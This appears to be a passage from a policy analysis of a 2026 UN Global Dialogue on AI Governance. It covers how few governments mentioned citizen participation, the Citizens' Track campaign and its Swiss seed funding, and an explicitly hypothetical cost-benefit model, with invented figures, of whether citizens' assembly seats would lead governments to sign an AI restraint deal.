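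The UN's automatic transcripts of the two government sessions, *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, contain 56 statements. Ministers and other representatives made 52 of them for single countries and four for groups of countries. Three of the 56 clearly include citizens among those who should take part in governing AI:

- Cambodia called citizens "partners in operationalizing AI governance and ethics", alongside companies, academics and civil society.
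- Germany wanted the process to include the people AI will affect most directly, among them workers, learners and citizens.
- Chile said that governance in a democracy requires everyone's participation.

Ireland and Rwanda came close, with general remarks about hearing all of society or giving everyone an equal voice, and including them brings the total to five. No government asked for a citizens' assembly.

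The count is limited because most speakers had only three minutes before the organisers switched off the microphone, and several ran out of time. Some governments only submitted written statements, and Finland's is numbered 64. But a minister with three minutes will probably start with what matters most, so the short speeches are a fair guide to priorities.

More than half of the statements called for, or offered, help with skills, computing power, infrastructure or money. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Indonesia's minister described its position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills, and Zimbabwe and Pakistan backed a proposed global fund for AI. EJIL: Talk! also identifies access to technology as the recurring theme on which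 the Dialogue might produce commitments.

Many governments asked for a voice in AI policy, but for states rather than citizens. Tanzania wanted developing countries to have an equal voice in global AI policy. Pakistan's minister said that inclusion meant "a voice in writing the rules" for every nation, and that inclusion without investment was "an empty promise". Pakistan, at least, wanted both influence and resources, and would probably not have accepted influence instead of resources.

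The ministers at the UN didn't mention citizens' assemblies, which suggests that few of them would value one highly. It doesn't show that they would turn one down, because ministers can be expected to speak for states, and nobody in Geneva was offering them anything for giving up frontier AI.

### What the larger powers want

China's minister called the UN the main channel for governing AI and said that all countries have an equal right to develop it, whatever their size, strength or social system. He offered open Chinese models and help for poorer countries. China also works through a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, whose statement Zambia read out. The group wants AI developers to obey the laws of every country where people use their technology. Inside China, that rule would put Chinese content laws above any model specification.

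The American representative spoke about bilateral diplomacy and spreading American AI to partner countries, and said voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. Neither leading AI state proposed a formal role for citizens.

Governments also disagree about human rights, which many supporters of citizen participation appeal to. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, however, wanted AI grounded in human rights law. An assembly presented as a democratic right could therefore attract some governments and put off others.

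The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw governments and other participants converging on four points: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. Citizen participation is not among them, although the cooperation they describe includes "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means engaging organisations.

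The UK Prime Minister's Office has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it set out plans to seek the compact through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. An assembly could help with some of this, for example by choosing the people who carry out the checks. But the compact would be an agreement among governments, and citizen participation is not one of its four subjects.

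### The Citizens' Track campaign

A campaign called the Citizens' Track wants to change this. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes its first meeting, which more than 50 people joined in March 2026. They planned a position paper, a collection of evidence and an exhibition in Geneva that July. In May the campaign sent the Dialogue's co-chairs a written submission. Davies urged them in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to make use of people's desire to join the debate about AI.

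The position paper became *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper that warned of a public backlash if AI governance left people out. The campaign published it on July 6, the day the Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) explains the design. International bodies would consult the public, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a "docking point" would connect the two so that local conclusions reached international negotiators and communities received answers.

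The campaign also launched a case book covering more than 80 exercises in public participation on AI over five years. Together they involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. So organisers can get people to take part, but they have a harder time getting governments to act on what participants say.

The campaign launched the white paper on July 7 at an official side event of the Dialogue, a breakfast roundtable that Connected by Data says took place at the Geneva Graduate Institute. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies 2026) describes a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on July 8, after the Dialogue had closed. Negotiators could choose to hear about the idea, but the governments' agenda did not require them to.

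On July 31 the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which its website describes as practical steps to support a citizens' track. More broadly, the campaign wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. In September it began designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington. The campaign has until the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

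### The Swiss money

The Swiss foreign ministry, the University of Sheffield and two other organisations provided seed funding for the campaign. Switzerland contributed even though it cannot tell the members of a future community assembly what to think. This is good evidence against the claim that citizen participation has no value to any government.

The Swiss case is weaker evidence about restraint deals. Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva from June 21, 2027, and the campaign hopes to link its work to that meeting. A host government gains if its summit looks open and offers something new. Switzerland also cares about Geneva's standing as a centre of diplomacy. Its minister used part of his speech at the Dialogue to praise the city and invite everyone to the summit. He called for AI to be governed through processes open to many parties, but did not mention the Citizens'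 Track or a role for ordinary citizens.

Switzerland also gave much less than a forgoing state would, since it only contributed start-up money to a campaign that ran largely on unpaid time and other help in kind. A forgoing state would have to give up an AI industry, and nobody was compensating Switzerland for doing that. The Swiss contribution shows that Switzerland valued the campaign, but it doesn't show that a government would accept citizen participation as compensation for that loss.

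Other governments can benefit from the Swiss contribution without paying or promising anything, because the campaign aims to involve people everywhere. A government can also organise participation at home without a restraint deal, as Iceland plans to do. Its president told the Dialogue that the country would hold a national dialogue on AI in the autumn, with young people in a leading role.

### Four invented governments

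Because governments want such different things, the same forty places could be worth a lot to one and harm another. The table applies the formula for signing to four hypothetical governments, using made-up figures in billions of dollars a year. The places count as a gain from signing here on the generous assumption that the leading AI states reserve them for citizens of countries that sign.

The saving from legitimacy strictly belongs in $C$, but the table lists it with credit at home and channels to a rival's public so that everything the places add appears together.

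| Government | $S + T$ | $C$ | Balance without places | Legitimacy | Credit | Channels | Balance with places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy whose voters fear AI | 8.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Democracy whose voters want AI growth | 8.0 | 11.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| Large authoritarian state | 32.0 | 30.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Small poor state | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.21 |

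**The democracy whose voters fear AI** signs only if it gets the places. Its voters already favour restraint, so a ban costs the government less than the 10 billion in the original case, but without the places the deal is still half a billion short. The places cover that gap because they are worth 0.7 billion to the government, mostly in credit from voters who like the idea of having a say.

**The democracy whose voters want AI growth** also values the places at 0.7 billion. It has more to gain from legitimacy, since an unpopular ban is expensive to enforce, but its voters give the prime minister little credit for an assembly because they would rather have the industry. Before counting the places, it is 3 billion short of accepting, so the places alone don't change its decision. The leading states would have to add another 2.3 billion in chips, access or money.

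**The large authoritarian state** refuses the deal only because it includes places for citizens in the assembly. Signing would make the state much safer, since its rivals will hold back only if it does. State television can use the places to win the government credit worth 0.5 billion, but the government values the danger of uncensored opinions re-entering the country through AI models at 3 billion. The other parties could save the deal by leaving the assembly out or by letting the government vet its members.

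**A small, poor state** signs with or without places for its citizens. It has no prospect of building frontier AI, so it gives up little, and cheap access to good models is worth more than what it gives up. The places add about $10 million. A seat for the state itself on a body with real power might bring in more money, as Security Council seats have in busy years. But the leading states gain little from its restraint, since it was never going to build frontier AI.

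In general, the places decide the matter in favour of signing only when

$$0 < C - S - T \leq V$$

where $V$ now includes the saving from legitimacy. The government has to be short of signing, but by no more than the places are worth to it. The two democracies have the same $V$, and only one of them is close enough for it to matter.

Even for that democracy, the result depends heavily on $T$, the value of the access, money and security it receives. The table above sets $T$ at 5 for both democracies. Changing only that number for the democracy whose voters fear AI gives:

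| $T$ | Balance without places | Balance with places | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | Refuses either way |
| 5.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 | Signs only with the places |
| 5.5 | 0 | +0.7 | Signs either way |

The citizens' places change the decision only if $T$ is at least 4.8 and below 5.5. A cut-off like the one in June 2026 could easily push $T$ below that range. Suppose $T$ consists entirely of access to foreign models and falls in proportion to the time the country goes without them. If the cabinet expects to lose access for a little over two weeks a year, $T$ drops below 4.8 and the places are no longer enough to secure the deal. If it expects to lose about five weeks, $T$ is 4.5. A credible guarantee of uninterrupted access would bring $T$ back to 5, and the leading states could then complete the deal with either the forty places or another half a billion dollars' worth of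 chips.
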